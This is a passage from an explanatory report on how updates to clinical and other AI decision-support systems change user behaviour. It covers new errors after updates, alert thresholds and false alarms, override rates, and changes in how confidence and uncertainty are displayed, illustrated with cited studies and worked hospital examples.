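| MATH (harder mathematics) | +7.5 | 3,437 | 180 | 0.95 |
| MBPP (short programs) | +2.8 | 296 | 40 | 0.86 |

The gains on the exam questions and the school mathematics were similar, but the share of previously correct answers that became wrong was about 11 times as high on the exam questions. Even a large gain can come with many new errors. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 23.6 points higher than Llama 3 on MATH, yet it got 20% of the questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly wrong.

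The exam questions probably exaggerate the problem. The old Qwen got only about 42% of them right, so some of its correct answers may have been lucky guesses that users had little reason to rely on. The models were also small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

Running each question only once is another weakness, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked similar models each of 2,000 exam questions ten times and counted a change only if it was larger than random variation would explain. From Llama 3 to 3.1, 11.0% of questions reliably improved and 10.3% reliably got worse, for a net gain of 1.6 points in accuracy. Single runs missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes they flagged were noise. He estimates that three runs per question would be enough for a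 reasonably stable result with these models.

Cacioli also found that the changes clustered by subject. Llama 3.1 got better at economics, law and psychology but worse at physics. Qwen 3 got better at economics, psychology and physics but worse at law, although its total number of reliable losses was no higher than chance could produce. A lawyer who chose Qwen 3 for its higher overall score could have got a worse assistant.

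Sheng and Lu found that checking only the cases on which the old version was unsure is a fairly good way to find new errors on multiple-choice questions, but often little better than chance for programming. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), new errors can also occur in cases where the old version was confident. They are most likely when an update adds categories, as when the mammography application gained a new class of findings.

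If an update changes specific facts, the comparison should include questions about related facts. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) describes a suitable design. The researchers take facts up to five links away from the changed one, keep those the model knew before the update, and ask about them again afterwards. They also ask 50 unrelated questions to check whether the model has got worse overall. If a developer corrects the dose of one drug in a medical assistant, the related questions might cover that drug's interactions and its use in children.

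### Alerts, confidence and changed mistakes

If the system produces alerts, the developer should also compare how many the old and new versions produce and what share are correct (the positive predictive value), since both can affect how people respond. Transpara's update raised the number of top scores from 11,963 to 12,605, or about 5%. A radiologist who read 100 examinations a day would see roughly one more top score every two days. The cases used for these comparisons must resemble normal work, because a test set with extra cancers would make the positive predictive value look better than it will be in a clinic.

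An AI system's confidence scores can shift even if the display looks the same. Suppose doctors accept any fracture reading with more than 90% confidence. The old version exceeds 90% on 300 of the 1,000 X-rays and is wrong on 15 of them, while the new version exceeds it on 600 and is wrong on 60. The new version is more accurate overall, but doctors who keep following this rule now accept four times as many errors. The developer can detect this by counting the cases and errors in each confidence band for both versions.

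The 90 X-rays that both versions get wrong also matter. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that a different wrong answer can still cause trouble, because users may have learned to cope with the old one. For example, the old version might report healed fractures as new ones, and doctors know to check those reports against earlier X-rays. If the new version calls the same X-rays normal, doctors may not look at them again.

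Written advice is harder to classify as right or wrong. Echterhoff and colleagues score each version's text for similarity to a reference answer, then measure how many texts got worse and by how much. Such scores can miss a small but dangerous change, such as a missing "not", so an expert should read at least some of the old and new texts side by side. If an update lets the system decline to answer, the developer should also count the right answers that it now withholds. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) uses this loss to decide how readily a model should decline.

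### An update that users could not detect

Developers can't count on users to notice such changes. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) asked 252 online participants to identify people in portraits from the American Civil War. For each portrait, a facial recognition model returned a ranked list of possible matches, and the participant decided which ones showed the same person. Each participant did this eight times. The researchers randomly used either a 2017 Microsoft model or its 2021 successor, without telling participants which.

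Both models returned every candidate with a confidence score above 50%, but the old model returned an average of 378 candidates and the new one 20. Yet when participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous session, they were right only 48.87% of the time, close to chance. They recognised 57% of the changes, but also thought the model had changed in most sessions where it had not.

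| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of available matches that participants found (recall) | 56.05% | 62.64% |
| Share of claimed matches that were correct (precision) | 80.59% | 81.10% |
| False positive rate when no match was available | 25.4% | 27.5% |

Only the difference in recall was statistically significant. Recall here covers only matches that appeared in the results, so it doesn't measure whether the new model returned matches that the old one missed. The total benefit may therefore have been larger than 6.6 points.

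With the new model, participants also spent 16.7 seconds less per session, although they took 0.61 seconds longer over each comparison. Their odds of declaring a match were 46% higher. Better candidates may explain some of the extra matches, and the shorter lists may explain much of the time saved. Participants who thought the model had changed behaved almost the same as those who did not, so their behaviour seems to have depended on the results they saw.

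The participants were not historians and had no long experience with the old model for an update to disrupt. Mohanty and colleagues therefore also ran a two-week diary study with ten active users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying such portraits. These users knew the old model and could switch between it and the new one. They preferred the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27 and both for 19. Some liked the shorter lists, while others missed the chance of an unexpected find.

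Ten experienced users who knew about the update often gave conflicting explanations of the models. Some thought the old model was slower, though both took the same time. One concluded that the new model could read text on the photos. Ten people are too few to show how common such beliefs are, but these users did not reliably work out what had changed, despite their experience. A developer that wants to tell users what changed needs to compare the two models itself.

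### Choosing cases for the human test

A random sample would contain too few of the cases that matter. In the fracture example, the updated system makes new errors on 6% of X-rays, so a random sample of 50 would include about three of them. The developer should instead choose cases from each group that the comparison identified.

| Cases to include | What they can show |
|---|---|
| New errors in groups that users trust | Whether users accept wrong advice that they no longer expect |
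| New errors elsewhere | Whether normal checking catches them |
| Fixed errors | Whether users benefit from the improvement or still reject the advice |
| Different wrong answers | Whether users' old ways of coping still work |
| Cases that gain or lose an alert, or move to another confidence band | Whether users respond differently or take longer |
| Cases that both versions get right | Whether users still accept good advice, and how long they take |

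The last group should be large, because users who meet an error in every other case will soon become suspicious and check more than usual. If the comparison finds too few real errors of an important type, testers can plant some. Some participants should know the old version well. Hatherley argues that updates are most troublesome for users already familiar with a system and confident in it, and people who have never used the fracture detector would have no habit of trusting it on wrists.

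Because the test contains more errors than normal work, the developer has to adjust its results to estimate how many errors doctors would accept in practice. Suppose doctors in the test accept 70% of the new errors on wrists and 20% of those elsewhere. If the comparison found 45 new errors on wrists and 15 elsewhere per 1,000 X-rays, doctors would accept about 35 new errors per 1,000 X-rays in practice, about 32 of them on wrists.

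## Changes to alerts and alert thresholds

A hospital or developer can change a system's alerts without changing the model behind them. Someone has to decide when a risk score becomes an alert and what happens on the screen when it does. An update can alter any of these settings:

- The threshold is the score at which the system raises an alert.
- The tier is the level of seriousness that the system gives the alert.
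- The interruption style determines how easily a user can ignore the alert. A passive icon waits until a doctor looks at it, a pop-up covers her work, and a hard stop blocks her order until she changes it. The system at Hokkaido University Hospital that Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, studied falls between the last two, since doctors need a password to override it.
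- The repeat rule determines how soon the system can alert again about the same patient.

Developers usually set alert thresholds low because missing an emergency seems worse than raising a false alarm. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach and describes its drawback, the "cry wolf" effect, in which people respond to alerts more slowly or less often after many false alarms.

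### How people respond to false alarms and misses

Meyer, in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, distinguished compliance with alerts from reliance on silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. In theory, false alarms give a nurse reason to doubt alerts, and misses give her reason to doubt silence.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people keep compliance and reliance separate. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no aid. The others had an aid that announced failures aloud and was either perfect, prone to false alarms (32 false alarms and no misses) or prone to misses (32 misses and no false alarms). The researchers told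 the students which type of error to expect.

| Aid | Correct alarms that students accepted | Response time when the alarm was correct | Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.91 s (same trials, no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 96% | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 93% | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 100% | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

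Students with the false-alarm-prone aid still accepted almost all the correct alarms, but they took four times as long as those with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. They were even slower than students without an aid. They also accepted 35% of the false alarms.

False alarms also made students rely less on the aid's silence. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students using it could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. But even in trials without an alarm, they tracked the target less accurately than students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they kept watching the gauge.

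Misses had a narrower effect. Students with the miss-prone aid answered its alarms as fast as those with the perfect aid, and they caught 95% of the failures it missed. But watching for those failures apparently made them less accurate on the tracking task.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms do more damage because people notice them immediately but may not notice a miss. Eye-tracking data in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, are consistent with this. Frequent false alarms drew pilots' eyes towards the gauges and away from their other tasks.

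The experiment was small, with eight students in each group, and each aid made only one type of error, while most real systems make both. Meyer's students, by contrast, adjusted only partly to how reliable a warning was and kept responding to invalid warnings throughout the experiment. Some driving-simulator studies cited in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. *Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors* (2022), a meta-analysis of eight publications, found that people followed automation more as its alerts and silences became more reliable, and that their reliance on silence changed more than their compliance with alerts. Testers can therefore predict the direction of the effect fairly well, but not its size. After a threshold change, they need to watch what nurses do about patients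 without alerts as well as how they respond to alerts.

### Systems that are almost never wrong

Some updates remove so many errors that users stop catching the few that remain. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2021) asked 73 people to monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two errors, a miss and a false alarm. Only 34% of participants caught the miss, and 67% caught the false alarm. Participants who overlooked an error came to trust the system more.

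The students in Dixon's study caught 95% of their aid's misses, but they had a different task and knew to expect misses. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a more direct comparison, in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people working without it.

A more sensitive system can still be worth having. Suppose a system misses 30 of 200 deteriorating patients and nurses find half of those 30 themselves, leaving 15 unnoticed. If an update cuts the misses to two and the nurses find neither, only two patients go unnoticed. The greater danger is that a data fault or another update later makes the system miss 30 patients again, and nurses who have lost the habit of looking may find very few of them.

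### Alerts that mark the wrong place

Two versions of a system can raise the same number of false alarms and still affect users differently. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested professional airport screeners, who had to find explosives, guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. The screeners used software that marked only possible explosives.

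Every screener saw 48 correct alarms and 32 wrong ones. In one group, all the wrong alarms were on harmless bags. In another, they were all on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image, and the third group saw an equal mix. Screeners missed about eight percentage points more of the knives when some or all of the wrong alarms were on bags with weapons, possibly because a wrong mark made them stop searching too soon. Every group found 90% to 93% of the explosives, and compliance with correct alarms did not differ between groups.

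The same could happen on a ward if a sepsis alert appears for a patient who is bleeding internally. A nurse might look for signs of infection, find none and move on. A developer comparing two versions should therefore keep a separate count of false alarms for patients with a different serious problem.

### A lower threshold on a hospital ward

In this invented example, a system assesses every patient on every shift and alerts nurses to those who may be deteriorating. Over 10,000 patient-shifts, there are 200 deteriorations. Version 2 uses the same model as version 1 but has a lower alert threshold.

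| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70% | 85% |
| Specificity | 95% | 90% |
| Hits | 140 | 170 |
| Misses | 60 | 30 |
| False alarms | 490 | 980 |
| Positive predictive value | 22% | 15% |
| Handling time at three minutes per alert | 1,890 minutes | 3,450 minutes |

Such predictive values are realistic. *Machine Learning Model for Sepsis Prediction in Prolonged and Chronic Critical Illness* reports values of up to 21% for its own model and cites 29% for another model on a general ward. The additional alerts are correct less often than the average alert. Version 2 raises 520 more alerts than version 1, and only 30 of them, or about one in 17, are correct.

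The number of deteriorations that nurses detect depends on how they respond:

detections = hits × share of true alerts acted on + misses × share found unaided

With version 1, nurses act on 80% of true alerts and find 50% of the cases it misses themselves. If they behave the same way with version 2, they detect more deteriorations. But suppose the extra false alarms reduce these shares to 60% and 30%.

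| | Calculation | Detections |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 140 × 0.8 + 60 × 0.5 | 142 |
| Version 2, same behaviour | 170 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.5 | 151 |
| Version 2, changed behaviour | 170 × 0.6 + 30 × 0.3 | 111 |

The model flags 30 more deteriorating patients, but the nurses detect 31 fewer. Most of the loss comes from the alerts they no longer act on. Even if they still found half of the missed cases, they would detect only 117.

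A much smaller change in behaviour would cancel the benefit. Assuming nurses still find half of the missed cases, version 2 does better than version 1 only if they act on at least 75% of true alerts. A fall from 80% to 74% would be hard to notice in daily work, and a test with few true alerts could easily miss it.

The experiments above don't establish how far the response would fall. Students in Dixon's experiment accepted 93% of correct alarms when 56% of all alarms were correct, but it isn't safe to extrapolate from 56% to 15%. Workload alone probably wouldn't cause the assumed drop. On a ward with 30 patients, version 2 raises three or four alerts per shift instead of about two, and handling them takes about ten minutes instead of six. The workload would be heavier if the system alerted repeatedly about the same patient or if nurses already had many other alarms to answer. The share of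 cases nurses find unaided could rise or fall, since false alarms might make them watch everyone more closely, while fewer misses might persuade them that patients without an alert are safe.

The calculation also treats a late detection as equal to a prompt one. Dixon's false-alarm group lost little more than a second per alarm, but a nurse who expects a false alarm may finish another task first, which could cause a much longer delay.

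### Why a high override rate can be correct

If the nurses in the ward example judged every alert perfectly and dismissed only the false ones, they would override 78% of version 1's alerts and 85% of version 2's. The override rate would rise even though their judgement had not worsened. A manager who demanded an override rate below 50% for version 2 would be asking nurses to act on more than 400 false alarms.

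Doctors override most drug alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found override rates from 46% to 96%. Reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of those overrides appropriate. In one of the studies, doctors overrode 93% of dose warnings and reviewers agreed with 89% of those decisions, so doctors wrongly overrode about one dose warning in ten.

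Even a carefully chosen set of alerts produces many overrides. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in American primary care clinics that had already tried to remove unimportant ones. Prescribers accepted 40% of the alerts. Reviewers then took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68% of them appropriate. The rest exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. The share of appropriate overrides may have been different among prescribers who overrode less often.

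The log may also record an override when the doctor responded sensibly to the alert. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors in a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts. Their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). Some may have clicked the quickest reason. But *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a doctor can override an alert and then order an ECG or stop one of the drugs because of it.

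A change in the override rate after an update is a reason to investigate, and reviewing individual cases is the only way to tell good overrides from bad ones.

### Removing alerts and sorting them by severity

The simplest remedy for too many alerts is to remove the least important ones. An American hospital raised its threshold for drug-interaction alerts from intermediate to severe, and *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compared the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of medication orders that triggered at least one alert of any type fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. About 22,600 fewer orders triggered an alert, or roughly 150 fewer a day.

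Doctors had accepted only 5.3% of alerts before the change, so most of the removed alerts would probably have made no difference. But if that average rate also applied to the removed alerts, doctors would have acted on around 1,200 of them. The true number could be lower, since doctors may well have paid less attention to intermediate alerts than to severe ones.

Override logs cannot reveal harm from removed alerts, because clinicians have nothing to override. Michaels, Stanaj and colleagues (2024) describe a better check in *Impact of revised criteria set on electronic early-warning infection alerts*. A New York hospital system changed its criteria for sepsis alerts during childbirth, including the heart rate that counted as abnormal. The researchers compared alert rates over eight months before the change and eight months after it. Clinicians also read the records of patients diagnosed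 with sepsis to find those who had become ill without an earlier alert.

Tiering keeps the less serious alerts but makes them less intrusive. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals, only one of which sorted its alerts by severity. The slide *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates* gives the results. Doctors at the hospital with tiers accepted 100% of the most serious alerts because a hard stop left them no choice, while doctors at the other hospital accepted 34%. The second tier is a fairer comparison, with 29% of alerts accepted with tiering and 11% without it. Fewer interruptions may explain this difference, but so may other differences between the hospitals.

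Tiering helps only if the top tier contains alerts that deserve attention. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* cites a study in which doctors overrode 87% of the most severe alerts. More than half of the alerts in that study concerned one anti-nausea drug combined with others that can disturb the heart's rhythm, and doctors overrode 96.5% of those. An update that moves a common, low-value warning into the top tier could lead doctors to dismiss every alert in that tier. If the top tier has a hard stop, a wrong alert can also keep a patient from getting a needed drug.

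### Pop-ups and passive icons

How much an alert interrupts the user can have a much larger effect than a typical change in accuracy. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. A statistical model estimated each patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. If the risk was at least 2%, the clinician saw either a pop-up or only a passive icon in the patient's record. Both designs used the same model and threshold.

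| | Pop-up | Passive icon |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

Clinicians documented an assessment in 8% of comparable visits a year earlier, before either design existed. A hospital that replaced the pop-up with an icon to reduce interruptions could lose most of the benefit.

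The trial also illustrates why testers should check what clinicians do after their first response to an alert. Nearly half the time that clinicians decided to assess a patient after a pop-up, they documented no assessment, though some may have asked the questions without writing anything down. No patient in either group had a recorded suicide attempt or episode of suicidal thoughts in the following 30 days, so the trial could not establish whether the pop-ups prevented harm.

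It also doesn't show whether the response would last. The 71 clinicians each saw an average of only about four pop-ups in six months, so they had little chance to tire of them. The ward nurses in the invented example would see almost that many in one shift.

### Repeated and graded alerts

A system that recalculates risk every hour can alert many times about one patient, so its predictive value depends on whether the developer counts hospital stays or individual predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examined the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model. When counted once per hospital stay, 14.5% of its alerts were correct (about six false alarms for each true one), but only about 4% were correct when counted by individual prediction (24 false alarms for each true one). The second figure is closer to a nurse's experience if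 the system alerts her every time it predicts sepsis. An update that allows more repeat alerts could therefore annoy nurses far more without changing the accuracy per patient.

Developers can reduce repeat alerts by setting a minimum time between them. The children's intensive care model in *P-WIN deployment* makes a prediction every 30 minutes but raises no new alert for 12 hours after an alert, so one alert could replace as many as 24. However, a nurse could reasonably dismiss the first alert, and the child could then get worse during those 12 hours without another. Allowing a new alert when the risk rises sharply would reduce this danger but add some alerts.

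Another approach is to wait for several warnings before alerting. *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* describes a system that does this and compares its performance on patient records with and without the wait. Waiting raised specificity from 80.1% to 96.8% and lowered sensitivity from 93.1% to 88.2%. The predictive value rose from 82% to 96%, but those figures imply that about half of the patients in the test had sepsis. On the invented ward, where 2% of patient-shifts include a deterioration, the same sensitivity and specificity would raise the predictive value from about 9% to 36%. False alarms would fall from about 1,950 to 320, and hits from 186 to 176. That looks like an excellent trade-off, although the remaining alerts would also come later, and a delay can be dangerous in sepsis.

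Graded alerts let a ward show more alerts without interrupting nurses for each one. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* proposes a traffic-light system for an English hospital, with a high threshold for red alerts and a lower one for amber. On the invented ward, version 1's 630 alerts could be red and interrupt nurses, while the 520 that version 2 adds could be amber and appear in a list.

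This helps only if nurses now find more than half of the 30 deteriorating patients in the amber group, because they found half of them with version 1, which gave no alert for these patients. If nurses come to read amber as "not red, so not urgent" and find only 30% of them, they will detect 136 deteriorations in total, fewer than the 142 with version 1, even if nothing else changes.

The developers tested the last three systems only on past records or with alerts that staff could not see, so nurses' responses to them are still unknown.

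The best alert threshold also depends on who is available to respond. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* recommends considering staff and intensive care beds, as well as the model's accuracy, when choosing a threshold. A threshold that works during the day may produce more alerts than a smaller night team can check, so a hospital should test any new threshold on both shifts.

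## Changes to how uncertainty is shown

Many AI systems display how likely a conclusion is to be right, and an update can change the form of this display. The table shows one X-ray reading in six forms.

| Form | What the screen shows | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Fracture, 82% confidence | Decide how high a score must be before she accepts the reading |
| Band | Fracture, high confidence | Accept the developer's choice of where "high" begins |
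| Interval | Probability of a fracture: 65% to 92% | Decide whether to act on the bottom, middle or top of the interval |
| Hedged wording | "This is probably a fracture" | Work out how likely "probably" is |
| Range of alternatives | New fracture or healed fracture | Choose between them |
| Abstention | No reading | Read the X-ray without help |

### Calibration

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the AI is right. Of 100 outputs marked 90%, about 90 should be right. If only 75 are right, the AI is overconfident, and if 98 are right, it is underconfident.

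The usual measure is the expected calibration error. The developer sorts outputs into bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

expected calibration error = sum over all bins of (share of outputs in the bin × |average confidence − accuracy|)

Suppose an AI assigns 90% confidence to 100 outputs, of which 80 are correct, and 60% confidence to another 100, of which 70 are correct. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 75%, but confidence differs from accuracy by 10 points in each group, so the expected calibration error is 10 points.

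An AI that gives every output a confidence score of 75% and is right 75% of the time has no calibration error, but its scores don't help anyone find the wrong outputs. The ability to separate right outputs from wrong ones is called discrimination. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

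Research on medical imaging has consistently found that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, according to *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026). Developers therefore have good reason to recalibrate them, usually by converting each old score into a more accurate one.

### Moving cases across a user's cut-off

In an invented example, a fracture detector classifies 1,000 X-rays, 810 of them correctly. The developer lowers its confidence scores to match its accuracy, without changing any classifications.

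| Type of X-ray | Number | Readings right | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 500 | 480 | 99% | 96% |
| Less clear | 300 | 210 | 88% | 70% |
| Difficult | 200 | 120 | 75% | 60% |

Doctors accept any reading marked above 80% and check the rest. When they check, they catch 80% of the wrong readings but also reject 10% of the right ones. Recalibration moves the 300 less clear X-rays below the doctors' cut-off.

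| | Old scores | New scores |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays that doctors check | 200 | 500 |
| Overrides | 76 | 169 |
| Wrong readings accepted | 126 | 54 |
| Right readings rejected | 12 | 33 |
| Wrong final decisions | 138 | 87 |

The doctors make fewer mistakes, but they override more than twice as many readings. If each check takes a minute, they also spend five more hours on the same X-rays. Without those five hours, they might check less carefully or lower their cut-off, and lose some of the benefit.

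Users can also learn to correct for misleading confidence scores. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 online participants an animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgement of which colour was most common and its confidence in that judgement. Participants then judged whether the AI was right. The colours were equally common, so participants could learn only from the confidence scores and the feedback after each of 50 trials. The AI was right half the time in every group.

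| AI's confidence scores | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high confidence meant probably wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers described this learning with an equation in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)):

log-odds that the user thinks the AI is right = b + w × log-odds of the displayed confidence

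Here b is the user's general trust in the AI and w is how strongly they respond to its scores. When the scores were too high, average b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while average w rose from about 0.5 to about 2.8. These averages imply that participants initially expected the AI to be right whenever its confidence was above roughly 25%, and by the end only when it was above about 66%, which was closer to the best cut-off of 75%.

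A doctor who has worked with an overconfident system may have raised her cut-off in the same way. If the developer then corrects the scores, she will check many readings unnecessarily until she learns the new scale. The experiment doesn't show how long that would take, because no participant's scale changed partway through and, as in the box-sorting game, everyone got immediate feedback.

Reversed scores were much harder to learn. Of the participants who saw them, 44% failed to get above 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in the other groups. An update that replaced a risk score with a confidence score could cause a similar problem. A 20% risk of sepsis would become 80% confidence that the patient does not have sepsis, and a nurse used to the old display could misread that as an 80% risk.

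### Percentages and bands

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that showing an AI's confidence scores can change when people trust it, but may not improve their decisions. They asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. For each person, workers made their own prediction and then chose between it and the AI's. Some saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. Some had to choose without seeing the AI's prediction.

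Workers who saw the AI's confidence scores chose its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%. Workers who didn't see the scores chose it about equally often at every confidence level. But the scores made no significant difference to the accuracy of the final predictions. The workers were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI 75%. Rejecting the AI's advice when its confidence was low did not help, because the workers were no more accurate than the AI in those cases. They usually agreed with it already when its confidence was high. Each of the eight groups had only nine people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

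Cases that are difficult for an AI can also be difficult for the professionals using it. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looked for disease in the oesophagus with an AI's help. In cases where wrong advice led them to change a correct decision, they were less confident and the AI's assessment was often unstable. The study did not test whether showing them the AI's confidence would have helped.

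A confidence band (high, medium or low) is quicker to read than a percentage and leaves less room for interpretation. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) chose bands for their experiment in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* because one earlier study had treated 75% as high confidence and another as medium. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice marked with one of these bands and could change their answer. The AI was right on ten of the 20 puzzles.

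On eight puzzles the label matched the advice, showing high confidence for right answers and low confidence for wrong ones. On seven it was misleading, showing the reverse, and on the other five it showed medium confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after advice with a matching label, but by only 2 points after advice with a misleading one. Fregosi and colleagues also calculated two odds ratios, where a higher ratio means more of the error.

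| Error | Matching label | Misleading label |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up a right answer after wrong advice | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Keeping a wrong answer despite right advice | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Showing low confidence on good advice therefore did a lot of harm. But the experiment compares two extremes. Recalibrating a real product would probably have a smaller effect, because even a well-calibrated AI is sometimes wrong when its confidence is high.

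When an update replaces percentages with bands such as "high", the developer's cut-off may replace the user's. If "high" begins at 70%, a doctor who used to accept only readings above 80% may now also accept those between 70% and 80%. She would override fewer readings and finish sooner, but accept more errors. If a later update moved the boundary to 85%, she would have more readings to check, even though no score had changed.

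### Intervals

An interval shows how imprecise an estimate is, but its width also depends on how often the developer wants it to contain the true value. Suppose a hospital's AI predicts a six-day stay for a patient, with a 95% interval from two to ten days, and an update then replaces this with an 80% interval. If the errors follow a bell curve, the new interval would run from about 3.4 to 8.6 days, making the prediction look more precise even though its precision hasn't changed.

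If a bed manager reserves each bed until the upper end of the interval, she now releases this bed more than a day earlier. The share of patients who stay longer than she planned rises from about one in 40 to one in ten. She may also plan faster and ask doctors for a second opinion less often, because narrow intervals give her less reason to hesitate. Showing only "six days" could have an even stronger effect, because she would have to guess how much spare time to allow.

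### Hedged wording

Language models usually express uncertainty in words, if at all. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge, from a model's text alone, how likely its answers were to be right. The researchers separately measured the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer. They used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

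The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, but participants who read the models' normal explanations did little better than chance, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60. Participants also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' probabilities contained information about likely errors that their explanations did not convey.

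In a second experiment, the answers began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and participants' confidence rose and fell with the wording. Steyvers and colleagues then selected the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Participants judged the accuracy of these responses better, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate than before, because most lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a correct one. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

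Hedging can improve people's answers under some conditions. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 404 people. According to its published summary, expressions of uncertainty made participants rely less on the AI's wrong answers to medical questions and answer more accurately. First-person phrases had the clearest effect.

A new version of a language model may hedge more or less than the old one, even if the developer did not intend it to. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models hedged little, and a study in which they reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations. If an update changes "this is probably a fracture" to "this is a fracture", doctors may accept more readings and spend less time on each, even if the model's accuracy has not changed.

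### Ranges of alternatives

An AI can list every answer it cannot rule out instead of giving one answer with a score. Conformal prediction chooses the list so that it contains the right answer at a fixed rate, such as 90% of the time. The developer runs the model on cases with known answers to find the score cutoff that achieves this rate. The list then includes every answer that meets the cutoff, so it is longer for harder cases.

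The 90% is an average over all cases, so when a list has a single diagnosis, that diagnosis is not necessarily 90% likely to be right. With a longer list, a doctor could choose only from its entries, look for evidence that distinguishes them, or form her own opinion first and use the list as a check. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use such a list is less clearly defined than the best way to use a calibrated probability.

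*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) found that people made more accurate decisions with these lists than with the alternatives in every task, such as recognising objects in photographs. Lists with one answer helped most. The lists did not consistently make people faster or slower, although everyone took longer over cases that were difficult for the model.

If an update raises the share of lists guaranteed to include the right answer from 90% to 95%, the lists get longer. They omit the right answer half as often, but the doctor has more alternatives to consider and may stop reading lists that rarely narrow her choice. If she usually treats a list with one answer as settled, she'll also have fewer cases she can finish quickly.

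### Abstention

An AI can also withhold an output when it is unsure. If the fracture detector gave no reading on the 200 difficult X-rays, the accuracy of the readings it did give would rise from 81% to 86%, although it would be no better at reading X-rays. It would withhold 80 wrong readings and 120 right ones, and doctors would have to read those X-rays without help.

Developers often assume that people decide as well after an AI abstains as they would without it. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in nine American states. The clinicians read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have several of these conditions or none.

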